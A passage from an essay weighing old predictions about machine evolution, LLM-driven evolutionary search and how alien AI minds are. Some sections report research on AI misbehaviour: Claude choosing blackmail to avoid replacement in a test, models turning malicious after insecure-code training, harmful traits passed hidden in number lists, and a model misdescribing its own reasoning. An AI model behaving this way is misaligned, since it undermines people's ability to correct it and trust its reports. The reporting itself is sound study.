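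The test can show that growth continued for as long as an experiment ran, but not that growth has no limit. It also does not show whether new traits build on earlier ones or merely recombine them. A later set of measures called MODES tracks several features of open-endedness, but some of them make sense only in Avida. These problems make success hard to prove, but they matter less for a system like Tierra, in which growth visibly stopped.

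### Capable AI came from gradient descent

While digital organisms stalled, a different method produced capable AI. Farmer and Belin had mentioned two promising approaches to software, programs that imitate neurons and programs that alter themselves through "genetic" changes. The first approach won, mainly because of gradient descent, the procedure that makes the small corrections to a model's weights during training. For each weight *w*,

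new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

where *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has a single weight, its error is (*w* − 3)², and *w* starts at 0. The error is 9 and its slope is −6. If *η* is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step moves the weight to 1.08 and the error falls to about 3.7.

Selection could find the same improvement in another way. Start with equal numbers of three models, whose weights are −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The third has the smallest error, so it leaves the most copies. If a variant makes up a share *p* of the population and leaves *f* copies, while the average variant leaves *F*, then

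new *p* = *p* × *f* / *F*

In this equation, the variants stay the same while their shares change. Gradient descent instead changes a single model in a direction calculated from the error.

Gradient descent performs about as well as random changes when a model has one weight, but it is far more efficient when there are many. In a model with *N* weights, a small random change typically alters the error by about 1/√*N* as much as a change of the same size along the slope. With a trillion weights, that is a millionth as much. About half of the random changes also make the model worse. Calculating the slope for every weight at once takes only a few times as much computing as measuring the error, but biological evolution had no way to do this calculation.

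Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, see more resemblance between training and evolution. They describe the random starting weights as a pool of variation, from which training strengthens useful patterns and weakens others. But they add that training cannot create new variation without disturbing what the model has already learned, so the cycle of variation and selection does not repeat as it does in evolution. The comparison helps explain why training settles down, but strengthening a pattern still differs from natural selection, in which successful variants leave more offspring.

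Later training can look more like selection among varied answers. A model may produce several answers to a problem, which a program grades, and the weights are then changed to make better answers more likely. But developers choose the problems and the grading, and there is still only one set of weights.

Gradient descent succeeded without being open-ended. Its target, such as predicting the next word, stays fixed while the model improves. Such a simple target is productive because of the text the model learns from. Predicting text about chemistry, law and programming requires some grasp of all three, whereas a Tierra organism had little to adapt to except other short programs.

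### Evolution with a language model as the source of mutations

Language models have revived evolutionary search because a model trained on human code can propose sensible changes to a program instead of random ones, and the changed program usually still runs. Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial life would need programs that could write other programs.

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that helped improve the company's chips and training code, works this way. So does the self-editing agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). A third example is the system in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory.

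| System | What varies | What selects | Example of a gain | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code that solves a given problem | The score from an evaluation program | Multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, instead of the 49 in a 1969 method | The user, who usually supplies the evaluation program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a programming agent, but not the weights of its language model | Scores on programming tests | Raised the share of real software problems solved on one test from 20 to 50 percent | The researchers, who choose the tests |
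| Digital Red Queen | Programs for Core War | Survival in battles | One unevolved program beat 1.7 percent of human-written opponents on average, while one evolved program beat or tied 27.9 percent | The researchers set the rules, and earlier winners provide the opposition |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and "mutates" some of the better ones. People do a lot of the work before the search begins. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. Choosing what to measure can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method also works without Google's own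 software. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the self-editing organisms that Farmer and Belin described. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Because such proofs are impractical, the Darwin version tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, has it edit its own code and adds the result to the archive if it works well enough. The archive includes agents that are not the current best, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Similarly, the path to EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents partly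 by how well their descendants do.

Digital Red Queen makes its opponents harder to beat over time. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini writes and alters programs until one does well against the winners of the earlier rounds. Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent were specialists. As a group, they beat or tied 96.3 percent of 294 such opponents, but a single program beat or tied only 27.9 percent. Over many rounds against earlier winners, the programs became better against a wide range of opponents, and one winner beat or tied 84.5 percent of the human-written programs.

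### Open-ended or just better search?

The newer systems are arguably open-ended. They have largely overcome the brittleness that Farmer and Belin considered the central problem, and their programs need not have a fixed maximum length or complexity. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it chooses parents or maintains its archive, but two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit their own self-improvement procedures. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the result as "fully open-ended systems" that make gains across several kinds of task.

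But agents can edit the procedure without finding a new purpose. If people keep scoring them on fixed tests, selection can reward only what those tests measure. Once an agent scores 100 percent, the test cannot favor any further improvement, just as Avida had nothing more to reward after the ninth operation. Researchers can write a harder test, but then they are supplying the open-endedness themselves.

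*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that these systems are mostly better search. It examined 121 runs of four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. About 30 percent of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew in 118 of the runs. The typical run found a good program and then stopped improving. On the programming tasks, it usually found its best program by about halfway through. The final program was typically only four to six generations removed from the first, so most of the work went into lines of descent that contributed nothing to it.

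Pelleriti and colleagues also separated the effect of new ideas from that of fine-tuning. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using 24 trials and no further evolution. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the full run, so much of the later evolution was an inefficient way to choose numbers. In one run, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

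The systems do sometimes find new structure. Major changes to a program's design were more likely than other edits to raise its score, although adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit. The runs were short, at 100 rounds each, and the four systems tested did not include AlphaEvolve. A longer run with a stronger model might avoid some of the repetition. Still, a system that keeps reintroducing code it has discarded is far less open-ended than the biosphere.

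Core War is a better test of open-endedness, because each winner changes what later programs have to beat. Tierra's parasites did the same for their hosts. But when Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs from different programs, the winners became more alike in behavior, though not in code. This convergence was weak and would take an exponentially growing number of rounds to complete. Change also slowed within each run, partly because each new program faces all the earlier ones. The second program is half of the third's opposition, but the hundredth is only 1 percent of the next one's, so the challenge gradually stops changing. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve together in one environment, which would be closer to Tierra with a much better source of mutations.

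On present evidence, these systems are better search methods, and sometimes remarkably good ones, but they depend on people for new problems. A population that kept inventing useful things to do after its designers had stopped adding goals, opponents and rewards would be a convincing counterexample. A language model might help to produce one if it could also set worthwhile new problems.

### Verdicts

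Farmer and Belin's main forecast is *not yet due*. Tierra showed within months that self-copying programs could evolve beyond their first design, but its evolution soon stalled, and no later system has clearly kept evolving. The forecast could still come true well before 2091, because the language models that now supply the mutations are improving quickly.

Farmer and Belin expected computers to have the raw power of a human brain by about 2025. By their own rough estimate of what the brain does, this is *borne out*. They also expected deliberate redesign to be much faster than random mutation, and so far they are right. But they expected the organisms themselves to take over the redesign eventually, and people still direct most of it, so this part of the forecast is only *partly borne out*. The Darwin Gödel Machine has begun to redesign its own code, but it cannot yet change the language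 model that writes the edits.

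## Are machine minds as alien as predicted?

The language model that writes the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits learned mostly from text by people. Early writers expected machine minds to be very different from human minds. In 1863 Butler imagined "glorious creatures" without jealousy or avarice, whose minds would be "in a state of perpetual calm", partly because human slaves would feed and repair them. He thought people would look up to them for their self-control.

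In *Shadows of the Coming Race*, Eliot's narrator pictures a parliament of machines. One "honourable instrument" fires an electric current at another, "entirely without animosity", and the current alters the national budget. The machines do the work of a debate without being aware of it. The narrator calls consciousness "an idle parasite" that makes people noisy and contributes nothing to what they do.

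The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. An alien from another planet would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on one island. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

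That thesis concerns what is possible, so no existing model could refute it. But Bostrom also wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values.

Some versions of the argument rely on counting possible designs, but engineers don't pick designs at random. If a mind's design takes a trillion bits to write down, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible designs, and hardly any would resemble a human mind. Similarly, nearly all books make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because people don't choose letters at random. Bostrom did consider machines that inherit human motives, but only ones copied directly from a human brain. Today's models pick up human traits from text.

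A machine could be alien in one respect and familiar in another, so the prediction needs to be divided into four parts:

- **Behavior:** it makes choices and judgments that people would not make.
- **Errors:** it fails where people succeed, or in ways that people don't.
- **Inner workings:** it reaches its answers by processes unlike those in a human mind.
- **Aims:** it pursues ends that no person would.

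### Behavior in psychology experiments

The best-known attempt to imitate human behavior is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *Centaur* (2024) and later in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in Nature. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices. Then they tested whether it could predict the choices of participants whose data they had held back from training.

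For each choice, a model assigns a probability *p* to the option that the person picked. The model's score is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower score is better, and raising *e* to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability. Centaur scored 0.44 (64 percent), the original Llama 0.58 (56 percent), and the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56 (57 percent). Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. The original Llama nearly matched them on average, although nobody had trained it to predict people's choices.

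However, predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses the left of two slot machines 50 times, notices that the machine has stopped paying, and chooses the right one 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that starts on the left and follows this rule on its own will never switch to the right.

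Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on its own in a task of this kind. It adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama, which was worse at prediction, switched between machines more like a learner would. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur failed to reproduce this, though Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored in a human-like way on the same task.

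Centaur may also predict choices without following the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialized models, although less well than with the real instructions. People's choices contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, that a program can use without knowing what the experiment is about. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether human-like behavior implies human-like mechanisms.

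Ordinary models are a better test of the early predictions, because nobody trained them to imitate experimental subjects. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 of them on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as whom to blame for an accident or what a speaker meant. It measured fit with *R*², which is 1 if the model's average answers rise and fall exactly with people's and 0 if the two are unrelated. The best model reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on those with video. When the researchers split the human participants into two groups and adjusted for the smaller samples, the groups' answers matched at 0.93 for text and 0.92 for video.

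An *R*² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, so these models are clearly not random points in Bostrom's space of minds, but they are not interchangeable with people either. Larger models fit people better, but the fit has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming. The gap between models and people doesn't seem to come from the models being too clever. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and people 79 percent, a difference that is not statistically reliable.

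The human benchmark may make the models look stranger than they are, because averaging over many people cancels individual quirks. A single person would probably also match a crowd's average less closely than another crowd would. A model asked the same question ten times gives nearly the same answer, which makes it more like one person than a crowd. But this sameness is still unusual, because millions of people may be consulting what amounts to the same individual.

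### Human biases and inhuman mistakes

Psychologists have cataloged many errors that people make predictably, and language models have reproduced a number of them. One is loss aversion, in which a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, the value of a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 is proportional to

6 − 5λ

Someone who treats losses and gains equally has a λ of 1 and should accept the bet. If λ is 1.96, the result is −3.8, so the person refuses.

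In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of three scientific papers that estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the paper reported a higher estimate, even though the papers treated loss aversion as a bias. A person who reads about a bias might try to avoid it or carry on as before, but would be unlikely to adjust their choices to match the published estimate.

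In another of their experiments, the models learned that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference doesn't show which currency people like, because 12 is worth more than 11. The models still favored Tenits in later choices. The bias looks human, but the models seem to have acquired it by imitating a choice without accounting for the reason behind it.

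Both models were old by 2026, and newer ones make different mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors found in earlier studies. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) scored answers as positive if they leaned toward a human bias and negative if they leaned away from it. Every model had a negative average, between −0.23 and −0.10. The exception was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. Models that reason at length before answering were no less biased than comparable models that don't. The negative scores may reflect overcorrection, since the models were trained on a great deal of text about famous biases. The test had only 30 questions, so a different set might give a different result.

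Other mistakes are harder to match with anything people do. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that write accurate summaries of real books and equally confident summaries of books that don't exist. It also describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. The size doesn't affect the count, but models did much worse on such problems than on the originals. A hurried child might also subtract the five small kiwis, so this mistake is less alien than summarizing books that don't exist.

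The clearest sign that machine minds are strange is how uneven their abilities are. In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar ones. In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That September, in a test of reading analog clocks called ClockBench, people were right about 89 percent of the time and the best of 11 models about 13 percent. Models have since become much better at reading clocks, as they have at most tasks they once did conspicuously badly. Their abilities are still uneven, but less obviously so. Wu and colleagues found that one model could match people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others on the same topic.

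### Inside the models

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, so their behavior reveals little about how they work inside. Researchers can instead compare a model's internal activity with a human brain's or trace how the model produces a particular answer.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than the original Llama's did, and much better than a traditional psychological model, although its training included no brain data. On scans of people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only about 0.007 higher than Llama's.

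Other tests in 2025 also found likenesses between AI models and people, without any training on human choices. Doerig and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of photographs, and its internal activity predicted the brain activity scanned in the visual areas of people looking at those photographs. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgments from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. Sixty-six dimensions could explain the judgments, and people could easily interpret most of these dimensions, such as whether a thing is an animal or food.

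These results count against the idea that a machine would divide up the world in a way we could not recognize. But a match with brain scans is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers, and a statistical procedure can often find some combination of them that tracks brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found that in one widely used set of scans, a sentence's length and position in the passage fully explained the apparent match between the brain and untrained models. A model could also organize objects the way people do and still reason about them differently.

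Addition is a good example of a process that differs from the familiar one. In March 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model whose parts were easier to interpret, followed the influence of each part on the answer, and then checked the results by interfering with the original. They found two routes running in parallel:

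1. One estimates the rough size of the sum, which it places near 92.
2. The other works out only the last digit. Because 6 and 9 make 15, the sum must end in 5.

The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. The explanation came from what people write about arithmetic and did not describe what the model had done.

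Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three smaller models use an odder method, storing numbers as points on a spiral and adding them by a kind of rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Still, both methods are comprehensible. People also estimate the size of a sum and check its last digit. Anthropic's researchers found a distinctly familiar process, in which the model chose a rhyming word before it began the line that would end with it.

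The published examples probably make models look more familiar than they are. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Processes that resemble human ones are easier to recognize, so the strangest ones may still be unexplained.

The written reasoning of some models has also drifted away from ordinary language, although most published reasoning is still plain. Models now often write out their working before they answer, and developers reward them when the answer is right. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that a model trained in this way mixed languages within its reasoning. Rewarding it for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but slightly lowered its scores. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published reasoning from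 OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that readers struggled to interpret. People's private notes can be just as unreadable to others, also because nobody rewards the writer for being clear.

### The character and the machinery behind it

Chatbots talk about their feelings, apologize and make jokes, which leads many users to think of them as a sort of person. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely such talk would be from a human-like mind than from a different one:

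new odds = old odds × P(talk if human-like) / P(talk if not)

Developers train models to produce human-like text, and this training would succeed with many kinds of inner machinery. Suppose that a human-like system would talk this way 99 percent of the time and a very different one 95 percent. Hearing such talk then raises the odds that a system is human-like by only about 4 percent. If visitors from another planet spoke of grief and embarrassment as we do, without having met people or read their books, their talk would be much better evidence of human-like minds, because they could not have copied it from us.

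According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", published in February 2026, a system that learns to predict text has to learn to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in it. In this account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. In related work, the researchers recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played 275 different characters. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the Assistant. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the Assistant, the models became more willing to claim other identities.

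If this account is right, a model may produce a human-like character using machinery that is not human-like at all. The Assistant's habits would then be a good guide to what the model does, as long as it stays in character. But the account doesn't settle whether the machinery has aims of its own, as an actor does outside a role, or only runs the character, as a computer runs a game.

The character is not as calm as Butler expected. In August 2025 users posted sessions in which Google's Gemini, stuck on a programming problem, repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Google blamed a looping bug. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns that correspond to 171 emotion words. In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, strengthening the pattern for desperation made blackmail more likely, and strengthening the one for calm made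 it less likely. The patterns affect what the model does, as emotions do in people, but they don't show that the model feels anything.

### Strange training effects and familiar villains

The most unsettling evidence about aims comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as praising dictators or recommending that AI enslave humanity. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did. A person's values would not normally change this way after taking a job writing bad software.

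The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was the same, so the effect depended on what writing it implied about the writer. This fits the idea of characters well. A villain would secretly sabotage a user's software, and training the model to do so seems to have strengthened villainous characters in general. OpenAI researchers later found an internal pattern associated with such characters, and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. The training spread in a strange way, but the aims it produced came from old stories about wicked people and machines.

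Strange mechanisms are likewise poor evidence of strange aims. A pocket calculator works in binary, which few people do, but nobody worries about its goals. Claude reaches 95 by two routes and a schoolchild by one, but both methods serve the same purpose. A murderer, meanwhile, can have an ordinary human brain. How a system computes can vary independently of what it pursues, much as Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can.

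Unfamiliar machinery is still a reason for caution. It makes a model's aims harder to check, because people cannot rely on the model's own account of its reasoning, as the addition example showed. It also makes the effects of training harder to foresee. Betley and colleagues, for example, found the effect they reported by accident.

Bostrom's claim that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like values holds for specialized systems. Programmers gave chess programs a single goal decades before anyone built a machine that could discuss ethics. But the most capable general systems acquired a broad mixture of human-like dispositions first, and nobody has a reliable way to replace these with a single goal. This result depends on the present method of building AI. A company that trained a general system mainly by trial and error, with little human text, might get something closer to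 Bostrom's sand-counter.

### Eliot's unconscious machines

Eliot's narrator claimed that machines would do work as complicated as human language, and would do it without consciousness. The first claim is true of today's models. The second cannot yet be judged, because researchers disagree about what consciousness is and which systems could have it. Some theories require a living body, while others require only the right kind of information processing. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) assessed the AI systems of the time against several leading theories. They concluded that none was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that was.

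Asking the models doesn't settle the question, since they were trained on countless human descriptions of experience. A model that gives a false account of how it adds might also give a false account of what it feels, or deny feelings that it has. Better tests compare a model's reports with its measured internal state. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that when researchers inserted the pattern for an idea into Claude Opus 4.1, the model detected and correctly named the idea about 20 percent of the time. That is some evidence of limited self-monitoring, which a system might have without experience.

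### Verdicts

The prediction that machines would behave in alien ways has not come true so far. Models' judgments differ measurably from people's but follow the same general pattern, and the largest models usually follow it most closely.

The prediction that machines would make alien errors is *partly borne out*. Earlier models shared many human biases, and at least one bias persists in recent models. But models also make up books that don't exist, reproduce a bias at the size reported in a scientific paper, and fail at tasks much easier than others they can do. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become stranger, because developers will probably correct the familiar ones first.

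The prediction that machine minds would have alien inner workings is also *partly borne out*. Models organize objects and ideas in ways people can recognize, but do some calculations in ways people had not expected. This verdict is especially uncertain because researchers understand only a small part of what happens inside a large model.

The prediction of alien aims is *not borne out so far*. People have written about the aims that models appear to pursue, including the harmful ones. Researchers infer these aims mostly from behavior, so they would miss a well-hidden alien aim. The verdict would change if a general model persistently pursued something that no person would want and that neither its training texts nor its developers' rewards could explain.

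Butler's prediction of passionless machines is *not borne out so far* either. Today's models don't get tired or carry grudges from one conversation to the next, but they imitate human distress as readily as human calm, and the imitation can change what they do.

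## How does training on human culture change what machines inherit?

A language model can act like the villain of an old story because people wrote the story and the model trained on it. Most early writers on machine evolution did not foresee this kind of inheritance. They expected each new machine to be a modified version of an older one, as watches descended from clocks. Today's models also get most of their knowledge from human culture, and they learn from one another. Natural selection depends on heredity, so what machines inherit, and from whom, affects how they evolve.

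### What plays the part of genes

Traits reach a new AI model through at least four channels: human text, older models' weights, other models' answers and published methods. No single channel does everything that genes do in animals.

Human text is the largest source of what a model inherits. A model that starts from random weights has no parent in the usual sense, but it learns English grammar, chemistry and the plots of novels from training. Successive models from one company resemble each other partly because they trained on much of the same text, as two students may give the same answer because they used the same textbook. This resemblance looks like heredity, although nothing passed from the older model to the newer one.

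Weights come closer to genes, since a computer can copy them exactly. When developers start a new model from an old one's weights, everything the old model learned carries over, because training changes the same numbers that developers copy. Animals cannot pass on what they learn this way, because changes to the body do not reach the sperm or egg cells. Models therefore inherit acquired traits, as Lamarck wrongly believed giraffes did.

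Developers can also train a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its own models to train versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from Meta. The Llama versions combined an American company's weights with a Chinese company's style of reasoning. Biologists call it horizontal transmission when traits pass between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring, as they do through genes in bacteria and through words in people. Turing came closest to predicting this for machines when he said that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

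Methods spread even more freely. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a design for processing text, and nearly every leading language model now uses some version of it. A laboratory that adopts a published method copies an idea rather than weights or text, and the idea can come from a competitor.

With so many channels, a family tree becomes a network. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a model whose starting weights came from Google, part of whose training text came from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, and whose final training used a method published by DeepSeek. They also moved a trait directly from one set of weights to another. They trained a version of Google's model on documents about a set of rules, worked out how much each weight had changed, and added the changes to a sister version that already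 followed instructions:

new weight = sister's weight + (trained weight − original weight)

If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, adding that 0.03 change to the sister version's weight of 0.47 gives 0.50. With such changes added, the sister version followed the rules somewhat more often, although it had never trained on the documents. Bacteria do something similar when one passes a small ring of DNA to another.

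### How much faster acquired traits spread

Inheriting what others have learned should make adaptation faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimated how much faster with a mathematical model. In each generation the environment takes one of two states at random, and only individuals that chose the action suited to that state reproduce. If the first state occurs with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the population chooses the action that suits it, the population grows fastest in the long run when *f* equals *p*. Any other choice costs it some growth:

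loss = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Lo and Zhao changed *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one individual in 10,000 already behaved in the way that suited the new environment. They then counted the generations until the loss fell to 1 percent of its initial value.

| Kind of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behavior is fixed, so the few well-adapted individuals have to outbreed the rest | about 145 |
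| Lamarckian | The rest also learn, closing 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation, and pass on what they learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, they also try out a change that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

The Lamarckian figure follows from the loss being roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*. After 22 generations, the gap is 0.9²², or about a tenth, of its starting size, so the loss is about a hundredth of its starting value. Darwinian evolution is slow because the well-adapted type starts out so rare. About 125 of its 145 generations pass before the loss falls to a tenth of its starting value.

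This puts a number on Farmer and Belin's expectation that deliberate redesign would outpace random mutation, but the number depends on the model's settings. If learning closed only 1 percent of the gap in each generation, Lamarckian evolution would need 223 generations, more than Darwinian evolution. The model also leaves out mutation and assumes that learning always moves in the right direction. When Lo and Zhao gave the learners a mistaken target, the learners approached it just as quickly, and trying more changes per generation got them there sooner. Ordinary training is roughly Lamarckian in this sense. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are a step toward agent-directed evolution, although people still choose the tests.

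### Family trees of nearly two million models

Researchers can observe some of this inheritance directly, because developers who adapt an open-weight model usually record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) applied the methods of evolutionary biology to 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They treated each model's public labels, such as its license, languages and task, as its DNA, and measured how much any two models' labels overlapped.

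Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as is true of living things. But siblings were usually more alike than parent and child, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent has 100 traits and random errors change 15 of them in each child, each child shares 85 traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 72 with each other, because each has its own errors. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if many of their changes are the same. It seems that different developers tend to alter a model in similar ways.

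Laufer and colleagues also found that licenses changed in about 15 percent of adaptations, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's license. Models that listed many languages gave rise to models that listed only English. Adapted models had documentation about half as long as their parents', and in about 30 percent of cases it included a phrase such as "automatically generated".

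In Darwin's theory, selection gives direction to undirected variation, but the variation on Hugging Face is already directed because people make the changes on purpose. However, labels are a poor substitute for weights. A new license does not change how a model behaves, and a description may be short only because its author was in a hurry. The study is therefore better evidence about developers' habits than about how models' abilities evolve. Its comparison of related models also left out merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents, and the records rarely show whose answers a model was trained on.

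### A trait hidden in numbers

Models can also pass on traits that their developers never see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student then named that animal as its favorite much more often than before. A teacher trained to give harmful answers passed on some of that tendency in the same way. The traits transferred only when the teacher and student had started from the same or very similar weights.

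The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two small open-weight models. LoRA adapts a model with little compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights fixed. With the add-on size that worked best, a student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about favorite animals, compared with 9 percent before training. Without a standard opening instruction that the student had seen throughout its training, the figure was 13 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

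Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behavior, which seems right for the models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and the company does not disclose how it adapts them for customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies. A developer who trains one model on the output of a closely related model still cannot be sure that reading the text and deleting whatever looks suspicious will remove a bad trait.

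### Large models as a cultural technology

If so much of a model comes from human culture, it may be a mistake to think of it as a new creature. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and producers know, though none of them understands the whole. A large model similarly summarizes an enormous body of text, and can also rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, describes a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind.

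On this view, human culture is what evolves, and models are a new way of copying it. Printing presses also changed which ideas spread, but people didn't think of them as a rival species. Butler was close to this position in 1865, when he described a pocket-book as part of its owner's memory.

The comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that works toward a goal for many hours. Lo and Zhao describe a case from September 2026 in which OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents shared partial results and built on the promising ones. In about 88 hours they proved that a smoothly driven fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. They then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check. The agents relied on centuries of human mathematics to prove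 a result that was not in any library.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as future self-motivated agents. They could fairly point out that thousands of agents pooling their findings resemble a research institute, which is also a social technology. But institutes also pursue goals, sometimes against their founders' wishes, so calling a system a social technology does not show that it is harmless.

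The psychologist Alison Gopnik, another of the four, has said she would change her mind if a system explored the outside world by itself and revised what it thought as a result, according to the John Templeton Foundation. Software agents partly do this inside a computer when they run an experiment, see it fail and try something else. What they learn usually stays in their notes, because their weights do not change while they work. Later models inherit a discovery only if developers train on it or it enters the text that people publish. The cultural view therefore explains well where models get their starting knowledge, but explains less as agents add more discoveries of their own.

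### AI text returns to human culture

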